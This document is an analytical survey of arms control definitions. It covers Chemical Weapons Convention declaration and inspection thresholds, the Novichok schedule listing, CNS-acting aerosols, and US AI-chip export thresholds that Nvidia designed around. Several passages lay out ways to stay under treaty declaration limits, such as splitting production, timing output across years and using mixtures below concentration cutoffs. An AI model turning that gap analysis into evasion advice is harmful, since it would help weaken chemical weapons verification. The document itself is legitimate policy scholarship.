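| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Making | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals together | Making | 200 tonnes at one site | 200 tonnes at one site |

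The last two rows cover plants that make no chemicals on the schedules. The UK National Authority (2016), which applies the Convention in Britain, explains that these plants matter because they are versatile. A plant that makes a pesticide one month may be able to make chemical weapons the next. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower threshold because many known chemical weapons contain at least one of these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as petrol, are exempt.

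An organic chemical is, roughly, a compound of carbon. Companies evidently find the category confusing, since a 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* added a flowchart for deciding whether a substance is an organic chemical.

Inspections are stricter for Schedule 2 than for Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors give 48 hours' notice, may stay for up to 96 hours and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At the other two kinds of site, they give 120 hours' notice, normally stay for no more than 24 hours and may see the records only if the host government agrees. No site receives more than two routine inspections a year.

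The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites and unscheduled plants at random, with some weighting, and can inspect only a limited number in each country. The annual maximum is three plus 5 percent of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. India's national authority, NACWC, most recently counted about 600 plants for unscheduled chemicals and 40 Schedule 3 sites. The formula gives 35 inspections for India, so the cap of 20 applies. If every site had the same chance of selection, each would be inspected about once every 32 years on average.

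These inspectors mainly look for scheduled chemicals. A plant that secretly made an unlisted poison would violate the Convention, but a routine inspection might not reveal it. Another government could still request a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere.

### A plant just under and just over the threshold

Suppose that a site makes one Schedule 3 chemical and sells all of it to a plastics company. Its government's duties depend on the year's output:

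| Annual output | Declaration of the site | Routine inspection under the Schedule 3 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 29 tonnes | No | No |
| 31 tonnes | Yes, in the range 30 to 200 tonnes | No |
| 199 tonnes | Yes, in the range 30 to 200 tonnes | No |
| 201 tonnes | Yes, in the range 200 to 1,000 tonnes | Possible |

The declaration gives the site's name, location, main activities and purpose in making the chemical. Because the government reports production as a range, the OPCW can't tell a site that makes 31 tonnes from one that makes 199.

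The ban applies equally to all four rows. If the owner of the smallest plant intended its 29 tonnes for an army's gas shells, those 29 tonnes would be chemical weapons, even though the owner has no duty to declare the site.

A company could try to avoid declaring its production by dividing it up. The UK National Authority's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), counts the total for the whole site, so adding a second building next door would not help. Two separate sites producing 29 tonnes each would stay below the threshold. But each government must also report national totals, and NACWC's rules require this above 30 tonnes. The OPCW should therefore see 58 tonnes of national production and no declared site to account for it.

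The 200-tonne threshold for routine inspection applies to a site's total output of Schedule 3 chemicals, excluding any chemical with an output of 30 tonnes or less. A site that makes 190 tonnes of one and 25 tonnes of another is therefore not subject to routine inspection under these rules, although it makes 215 tonnes in all.

The Schedule 3 threshold applies to each calendar year separately, so a site could make 29 tonnes of a chemical in December and 29 more in January without crossing it, provided the site made little more of the chemical in either year. Schedule 2 declarations are harder to avoid, because a site must keep declaring if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years.

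### Mixtures and families of chemicals

Many products contain small amounts of scheduled chemicals. The negotiators did not want every such product declared, so they exempted mixtures with a "low concentration" of a scheduled chemical unless someone could easily recover enough of it to pose a risk. They left the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all the members, to define "low concentration."

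In 2000 the Conference set the concentration limit at 30 percent for chemicals in Schedule 3 and part B of Schedule 2. This can exempt large quantities. A company that makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 29 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical produces 290 tonnes of that chemical, well above the inspection threshold, but need not declare any of it. A government must still declare any plant that has made these chemicals for weapons since 1946, whatever the quantity or concentration.

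Part A of Schedule 2 contains more dangerous substances, and the Conference did not agree on concentration limits for it until 2009, twelve years after the Convention entered into force. By then, governments had set their own limits, which varied widely (the United States used 30 percent). As a result, identical plants in different countries could have different duties. A low common limit would have meant new declarations, and perhaps inspections, for companies in countries with high limits, including some that made a part A chemical only as a by-product. Under the 2009 compromise, a mixture with 1 percent or less of a part A chemical needs no declaration. A mixture with between 1 and 10 percent needs none if the annual amount stays below the inspection threshold.

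Members took until 2008 to agree on what a term as basic as "import" meant for these declarations, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Chemists can often change a small part of a molecule and get a substance with similar effects, so a list of single chemicals would be easy to get around. Many entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules therefore name a family of chemicals. Where an entry gives alternatives for part of a molecule, the entry covers every combination except those the schedule exempts. The three schedules have fewer than 50 entries between them, but the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook covers 2,236 individual chemicals, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*.

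The family rule works much like the CFE Treaty's type rule for versions of a tank, except that it also covers chemicals nobody has made yet. But companies need more help to apply it, and NACWC gives Indian manufacturers special explanations for the six family entries in part B of Schedule 2.

### Turning weapons plants to peaceful use

The Convention required states to destroy their chemical weapons plants, including the buildings. It defines a weapons plant as any installation designed or used since 1946 to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. The definition also covers plants that make other chemicals that could serve as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants with a capacity of less than a tonne are exempt.

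A government could ask to keep a plant for peaceful production, but only in "exceptional cases of compelling need", in the words of Article V as the legal site Lewik reproduces it. The procedure is in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*:

- The government submitted a detailed justification and a plan listing the buildings and equipment it wanted to keep. For an idle plant, it had to do this within 30 days of deciding to convert and within four years of joining.
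- OPCW inspectors visited within 90 days, and the organisation's Director-General recommended conditions.
- The Conference decided, on the recommendation of the Executive Council, a body of 41 members. If any state objected, the parties consulted for up to 90 days first.
- The government and the OPCW concluded an agreement on verification before any work began.

The owner had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that set the buildings apart from ordinary chemical works. The converted plant may not handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and it may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the Executive Council decides that this poses no risk.

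For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter the plant at any time, see every area and take samples anywhere. The owner reports on the plant's activities each year. After the ten years, the Executive Council decides what further checks the plant needs.

Under New START, the owner chose the method of conversion, whereas under the Convention the other parties decided it before the work started. The Convention also has a better standard for how hard a conversion must be to reverse. A converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any ordinary chemical plant that makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. The strictness of this standard depends on the ordinary plants used for comparison, though, and a modern plant built to switch between products might need few changes to make something dangerous.

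The Convention originally gave states until 2003, six years after it entered into force, to finish converting their weapons plants. Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to turn its plant at Rabta into a medicine factory, so the parties added a paragraph that gives late joiners up to six years from their own entry. States declared nearly 100 weapons plants and converted more than 20 of them.

### Tear gas

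Article II defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling physical effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, the usual tear gas, is one. Police may use it against a riot, but Article I bars states from using it "as a method of warfare", so whether a CS grenade is legal depends on how it is used.

The tear gas CS is banned in war partly because troops under attack can't immediately tell it from a lethal gas, and they might retaliate with a lethal one.

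Ukraine says that Russia has used toxic chemicals more than 11,000 times since its full-scale invasion in 2022. In November 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* reported that OPCW staff had confirmed CS in samples from several incidents in Ukraine. Identifying the object would largely settle most arms control disputes, but this laboratory result shows only that someone released a chemical that police forces also stock. To establish a violation, investigators also need to know who released it and whether they used it as a method of warfare, which is why the British government called for the incidents to be attributed.

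### Chemicals that act on the central nervous system

The Convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riots, and perhaps that police may use chemicals other than tear gas, though Article II does not specify which.

In October 2002, Russian forces used an aerosol to end a hostage siege at a Moscow theatre. It acted on the central nervous system, as anaesthetics and opioids do, and was meant to put the hostage-takers to sleep. According to a US State Department statement reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 129 hostages died. The United States also worried that some governments were using the law enforcement exception to hide work on weapons.

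Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to close this gap. The Executive Council recommended their text in March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10. Under the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), using these chemicals as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

The reasoning starts from the types and quantities test. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. They spread unevenly, people react to them differently, and the user needs them to work fast, which presumably means a high dose. Nobody can adjust the dose for each person in a full theatre, as a doctor can when giving one patient an anaesthetic. The board also found that they are not riot control agents, because their effects go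 beyond temporary irritation. On this view, an aerosol of this type can't be consistent with law enforcement, even in small quantities.

The decision doesn't cover injections or darts, and it doesn't affect medical, veterinary or other permitted uses. But it seems to apply to stockpiling as well as use. If law enforcement no longer justifies these aerosols, a government that stockpiles them for its police has no permitted purpose for them, so they are chemical weapons under Article II.

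China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the decision in a *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021). They argued that the Convention lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose, and that no article bans these aerosols. They considered the decision an amendment because it changed the parties' obligations, and said that the Conference had exceeded its powers and the decision had no legal effect. They also objected to the departure from consensus. The *Statement by the Delegation of the State of Palestine* (2021) makes a milder procedural complaint. The delegation abstained on principle but did not oppose the decision's aim.

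Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, also objected that the decision did not name the chemicals. TASS quotes him as saying that there are about 10,000 of them, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. This is his weakest objection, because the decision applies only to aerosols for law enforcement, so pharmaceutical companies can carry on as before. A list would also have encouraged governments to look for a chemical that was not on it.

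The complaint about consensus is not strong either. Under the Convention, the Conference should seek consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and 85 of 95 votes is far more than that.

The argument about amendment is more serious. Amending the Convention requires votes in favour from a majority of all 193 parties, or at least 97, and no votes against. The text had fewer than 97 votes in favour and some against, so it would have failed as an amendment. Supporters therefore needed it to be an interpretation. One of them had said that it would impose no new obligations and only make clear what the Convention already prohibited (quoted in Dando 2020).

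The supporters have the better reading of Article II. The test refers to types as well as quantities, and the word "types" would have little effect if a state could declare any chemical suitable for police work. But ten members voted against the decision, so it did not merely record a shared understanding. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement on interpretation carries the most weight when all the parties accept it. The 85 supporters can treat a police stockpile of these aerosols as a violation, but a government that voted against the decision can reply that it never agreed to that interpretation.

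## The Novichok agents and the revision of the chemical lists

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its schedules for the first 23 years. During that time the schedules left out the Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union began developing in the 1970s. A Russian chemist had written about the programme in the press before states signed the Convention, but no government proposed listing the agents until someone used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The parties agreed to list them less than two years later.

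### What outsiders knew in the 1990s

In May 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a programme, later known as Foliant, to create a "fourth generation" of chemical weapons. The first generation was the gases of the First World War, and the next two were nerve agents. CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019), a University of Maryland slide deck, notes that the decision was legal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but no treaty yet banned making them.

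Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the programme, first made it public in the Moscow newspaper Kuranty on 10 October 1991, according to Encyclopedia.pub. On 20 September 1992, he and another scientist, Lev Fyodorov, published a longer article in Moscow News. The day before, they had told the story to an American reporter, who recalls in NDTV's *What a Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* that they hoped Western publicity would give them some protection. Negotiators in Geneva had finished the text of the Convention earlier that month.

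According to the Russian investigative outlet Proekt, security officers came to Mirzayanov's flat that autumn, and the authorities tried him in 1993 for revealing state secrets. The trial is hard to reconcile with Russia's later denials. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* quotes Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, as saying in March 2018 that the Russian Federation had never had a programme "under the group name 'novichok'". Read literally, his statement does not rule out a Soviet programme with a different name.

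The early reports did not give the agents' formulas. Some appeared in an American handbook in 2007, and Mirzayanov published six in his book *State Secrets* the following year, according to TASS.

### Why governments did not list them

Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the Convention. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) write in *Updating the CWC* that these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to advertise a new class of nerve agents to anyone who might copy it. Russia did not propose adding the agents either, because that would have meant admitting to the programme.

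The United States was still avoiding the subject after Mirzayanov's book came out. In a leaked cable, the US State Department (2009) told American delegates to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemicals, to "avoid any substantive discussion" of it.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the published claims in 2011 but could not verify them. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the publications disagreed about the agents' formulas. When the board looked again in 2018, it still found no reliable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat victims. The OPCW's Director-General asked all members for information. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent published papers and patents, which it had already cited to suggest that Western countries might have invented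 the agents.

Staying silent about the agents was reasonable in 1992, when few people outside the programme knew any of their formulas. It made less sense after 2008, when anyone could buy the book but the laboratories that might have to identify the agents had no confirmed data.

### What the gap meant in law

The Convention banned Novichok agents as weapons from the start, because its purpose test covers any toxic chemical. A government that had them as weapons also had to declare and destroy them. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of failing for years to declare development programmes that dated from the 1970s. This accusation did not depend on the agents being listed in the schedules.

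The gap mattered when a government claimed a permitted purpose. Suppose a state made a few kilograms of a nerve agent and said it was testing gas masks. The Schedule 1 rules on declaration, inspection and quantity applied if the agent was sarin, but not if it was an unlisted Novichok agent. The rules for unscheduled chemicals did not cover the Novichok agent either, because the laboratory made far too little of it.

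Kelle points out that some of the chemicals governments later proposed for Schedule 1 already belonged to a chemical family listed in Schedule 2. But the Salisbury agent was not on any schedule.

### Salisbury and the first calls for a change

On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury. At the end of June, two residents of nearby Amesbury became ill after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia and charged two Russian intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, although the OPCW's report did not call it a Novichok.

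Guatemala was the first to raise the possibility of changing the schedules, at a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council on 4 April. Two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But he could not start the process, because only a party to the Convention can propose a change. No party did so until October.

### The procedure for changing a schedule

Article XV allows changes to the schedules, and other administrative or technical changes, through a simpler procedure than formal amendment. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the Conference of the States Parties, which can approve it by its usual two-thirds majority. One government can therefore delay a change to the schedules but cannot block it, whereas one government could block an update to the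 CFE Treaty's list of existing types.

A change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of its approval, and parliaments do not have to ratify it. The Government of Canada nevertheless says the Novichok changes took effect for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date given by the OPCW.

The table shows how the two proposals went through the procedure.

| Step | Time allowed | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
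|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None set | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection | 90 days from recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted after changes |
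| Entry into force | 180 days from notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The first proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. If nobody had objected, it could have taken effect in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months.

### Two rival proposals

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichok agents, one of which included the Salisbury agent. They defined the families very broadly. Kelle cites an estimate of about 300 billion possible chemicals, not counting some variations.

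Russia proposed five groups. The first two came from the same two families but covered only seven chemicals in total. The third was another Novichok agent that Mirzayanov had described. The fourth consisted of carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Listing them would put chemicals from an old American research programme on Schedule 1 alongside the Soviet ones, which may have been part of Russia's motive. The fifth was a group of 14 chemicals that some publications had called Novichoks.

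Russia criticised the joint proposal both for covering chemicals that might not be very toxic and for leaving out other dangerous ones. The first criticism mattered little in practice, because even a very broad definition would hardly affect industry. The Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial use for any of the families it reviewed. The second criticism was fair, but Russia's own narrow entries also left out dangerous chemicals.

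The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Canada's ambassador said Russia "dissociated itself from consensus but did not break" it (The Moscow Times, *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees to Ban Soviet-Era Nerve Agents*). In February the Council voted against the Russian proposal because the OPCW's staff had found the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. According to the Arms Control Association, a Canadian diplomat said Russia had refused to drop this group, while the Russian embassy blamed the vote on "politicized causes".

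After the two objections in April, Russia suggested merging the proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused and wanted the Conference to decide on each separately. In September Russia dropped the fifth group, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. Russia could have forced a vote on the joint proposal but would probably have lost. By accepting it, Russia got four of its five groups approved.

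The result was four new entries on Schedule 1. According to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), they came into force on 7 June 2020, almost 28 years and eight months after the article in Kuranty. The procedure became available in 1997, when the Convention entered into force, but more than 21 years passed before anyone used it for these agents.

### What listing changed

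A state that makes the newly listed agents in a declared facility must now describe the facility to the OPCW, report its planned activities each year and accept inspections. Laboratories that make a total of less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt. An assassin needs much less than 100 grams, so listing the agents makes it harder to hide military-scale production but does much less to stop a government from making enough for a murder.

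The delay before a change takes effect also gives a state time to close a facility. The Soviet Union developed the agents at an institute in Shikhany. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site, officially because it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. Costanzi and Koblentz note that, if the demolition was complete by June 2020, the new entries would not require Russia to declare the facility. Britain could still argue that Russia should have declared the earlier weapons programme.

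The new entries cover finished agents but not the precursors used to make them. The Australia Group later added precursors to its export control list, but its members are a minority of the world's states and its controls don't include inspections.

### The argument over publishing a list

Supporters of listing wanted inspectors to be able to look for the agents. Inspectors need reference data to recognise a chemical in a sample, and the OPCW has since added data on several of the new agents to its database. The toxicologist Alastair Hay said the organisation could "now keep tabs on these chemicals", according to The Wire. The US government also argued that verification would deter states from developing the agents, as HSToday reported. Deterrence is harder to show, because inspectors mostly visit places that governments have declared.

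Publishing the proposals also clarified which agent the Salisbury attackers had used, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Controlling Novichoks after Salisbury* (2019). Outside scientists had difficulty assessing the accusation against Russia while governments kept the chemical's identity secret.

The main objection, which diplomats often raised during the negotiations, was that an official list could help someone make the agents. Mirzayanov's book did not entirely remove this concern, because an official list could still confirm which of several conflicting publications was correct. The joint proposal reduced the risk because its description was broad enough to fit hundreds of billions of chemicals, which gave little indication of which ones work as weapons.

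Secrecy was also difficult to maintain during the procedure, because governments that want to know how a list will affect industry have to tell companies what is on it. The OPCW did not publish the details of Russia's proposal, but in August 2019 the US Commerce Department described it in a public notice asking companies how the changes would affect them.

The other objection is that any list leaves something out. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz recommended adding another Novichok family and many more carbamates. The entry based on Russia's third group names only one chemical, and they also wanted to expand that entry to cover slightly different versions of the chemical.

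In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries came into force, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories identified the poison as a close relative of the newly listed agents, but it was not itself on any schedule. The attacker may not have chosen it because it was unlisted, since using an unlisted agent is just as illegal and an assassin would not expect a routine inspection with either kind.

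The schedules made little difference to the dispute that followed. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for an explanation. Russia sent a large collection of documents that did not answer their questions, and it accused Britain, France, Germany and Sweden of misusing the Convention. The other states did not ask for a challenge inspection. Kelle doubts that one would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about who was responsible.

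Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and that the parties should reaffirm the purpose test. He also points out that a chemist can usually work out whether a substance belongs to a broad family of chemicals, but officials without training in chemistry often can't. A list of individual chemicals is easier for them to use but leaves out more related chemicals. Software could compare a substance with the family descriptions, but governments would have to agree on which software to trust.

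### Developments in 2025 and 2026

No government appears to have published a new proposal to change the schedules in 2025 or 2026. The recent argument is about epibatidine, the unlisted frog toxin that Britain and four other countries say killed Navalny in 2024. According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, Russia told the OPCW in February 2026 that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, a claim that contradicts the purpose test.

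Other governments have treated the toxin as a chemical weapon without waiting for a listing. On 3 July the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians for developing chemical weapons, including epibatidine (The Brussels Times, *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031*, 2026). Schedule 1 already includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so adding a third would have precedent. But scientists have studied epibatidine in the search for new painkillers, and a listing would bring some of that work under the strictest rules.

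Britain has instead supported a network of laboratories that could identify toxins of this kind. FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, also called for members to update the verification system, including through the Convention's 2028 review conference.

A lack of money may limit inspections sooner than any omission from the schedules. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that members had not paid about 20 million euros of that year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), she had asked every division to pause operational activities from the start of December.

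## AI chips redesigned to meet US export thresholds

The US government has defined AI chips in its export rules since October 2022, and it has rewritten the rules several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing products that fell just outside them. This is the fullest record so far of how a company designs around a definition of chips and how a government responds. Unlike a treaty, though, the rules are one country's law, so the US government can change them without anyone else's agreement. Nvidia also broke no promise, since selling a chip that needs no licence is lawful.

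### The October 2022 test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting traffic with its working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

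Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works with. A typical AI chip does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives about the same score for both. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions for requiring a licence. The A800, which Nvidia later made for China, had the same score, but its links ran at only 400 GB/s. Its connection to the host computer added about 64 GB/s, which kept the total below 600 GB/s, so it needed no licence.

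The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher data rate, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing the links with software that a customer could change. The company said nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

The H800 was a version of the H100, which does 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a score of 15,832. It reportedly kept all of that performance, with its links again cut to about 400 GB/s. It scored more than three times the performance threshold but needed no licence, because the rule covered only chips that met both the performance and link-speed conditions. The CFE Treaty's figures for a tank had the same weakness.

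Slower links matter most when a company trains a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly compensate for the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside part of each chip to manage communication.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data rate from the definition. Its commentary includes a reply to a company's question about calculating the rate, which says that the rate was kept, but the new definition contains no data rate test, and National Law Review (2023) confirms the removal. Under the new rule, the A800 and H800 needed licences.

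The revision also renamed the performance score total processing performance (TPP) and gave it a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Datasheet figures usually include this doubling already, so TPP is the datasheet figure times the bit length. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The formula excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise double the speed. The H100's headline figure of 3,958 trillion operations per second includes sparsity, so using it would give twice the correct TPP.

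Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processing silicon that is made with modern, non-planar transistors. The government added it to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be equally powerful. Half an A100, for example, would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the whole chip, about 6.0.

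For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper tier |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper tier |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower tier |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower tier |
| Anything else | | Not covered |

Exporting upper-tier chips to China required a licence, which the government would normally refuse. For lower-tier chips, the exporter could instead notify the government and wait 25 days for an answer. The half-size A100 would be in the upper tier. A quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248, would fall in neither tier, but the customer would need four times as many chips and a way to connect them.

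The table below applies the rule to five chips, using Nvidia's published specifications or, for the versions made for China, widely reported figures.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | TPP | Silicon area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Not covered |
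| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | Upper tier, but notification is enough |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 588.4 | 4,707 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | Exempt |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after this revision, with a TPP 1.3 percent below 2,400. This margin is smaller than those disputed over the Soviet SS-25 missile, but it didn't have to be estimated from intercepted signals, as those did.

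The H20 reportedly uses the H100's silicon with most of the processing units disabled. The disabled units still count toward the chip's area, which lowers its performance density. If Nvidia had achieved the same performance on a die smaller than 740 mm², the density would have reached 3.2 and the H20 would have been in the lower tier.

A designer could hardly get more performance out of a single piece of silicon without entering a tier. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 stays out of the tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires an area of more than 1,500 mm², and manufacturing equipment limits one piece to about 860 mm². Combining several pieces in one package could provide that area but would waste a lot of silicon.

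### Gaming cards and other exemptions

Gaming cards do much the same arithmetic as data-centre chips, so the rule exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. A gaming chip above that threshold requires only a notification. The government said it did not want its new thresholds to cover more and more consumer chips as those chips improved.

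The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, was above the US export threshold. The RTX 4090 D, made for China, has fewer active processing units and is 2 percent below the threshold. Its successor for China, the RTX 5090 D, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,750, compared with about 6,700 for the standard RTX 5090.

If Nvidia marketed the RTX 4090 D for data centres, its density would put it in the upper tier. The exemption therefore depends partly on how the seller markets a chip, but a customer may use it for something else. Workshops in China reportedly refitted RTX 4090s with coolers suited to servers.

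The rules also cover computers that contain a covered chip. One company asked for an exemption for computers with only one covered chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security refused because exporters could then avoid the controls by shipping chips inside computers. This part of the rules does not cover routers, switches, or single-purpose machines such as DNA sequencers.

### What the H20 kept

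The 2023 thresholds measured arithmetic, so Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic and left the rest alone or improved it.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

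The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory and faster access to it. Nvidia also restored the fast links between chips that it had cut from the A800 and H800, since the rule no longer mentioned such links.

The H20's slower arithmetic is a severe handicap in training, where a company would need between six and seven H20s to match one H100. When a finished language model runs for a single user, speed depends mainly on how fast the chip reads memory. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token, the H20 can read all 70 GB about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster.

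The H100 is faster than the H20 when serving many users, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20 reaches its limit at around 2,100 tokens per second in total, or 37 users. The H100 produces more in total than the H20 above about 44 users, and its output keeps rising up to several hundred users. Real systems differ because they also have to read each user's earlier text from memory and do a lot of arithmetic to process new prompts.

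When the government wrote the 2023 rule, it was mainly worried about training. From late 2024, companies released reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a larger share of computing went to running models. This made the H20 more valuable, although neither the chip nor the rule had changed.

In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in the H20. But the restriction covered only memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still buy it inside an H20.

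### The H20 decisions of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this six days later and said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. It said the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or the two combined. The government published no figures for these limits. Reuters later reported that the memory bandwidth limit was 1.4 TB/s and that Nvidia was preparing another chip for China, the RTX6000D, with 1.398 TB/s.

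In July Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences for the H20, and in August Donald Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip and questioned its security. Within five months, the H20 had gone from freely exportable to blocked to permitted for a fee, although neither its TPP nor the published thresholds had changed.

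### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China, and its rival AMD could sell the MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. These chips still need a licence, but the government now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. To qualify, a chip must have:

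- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s

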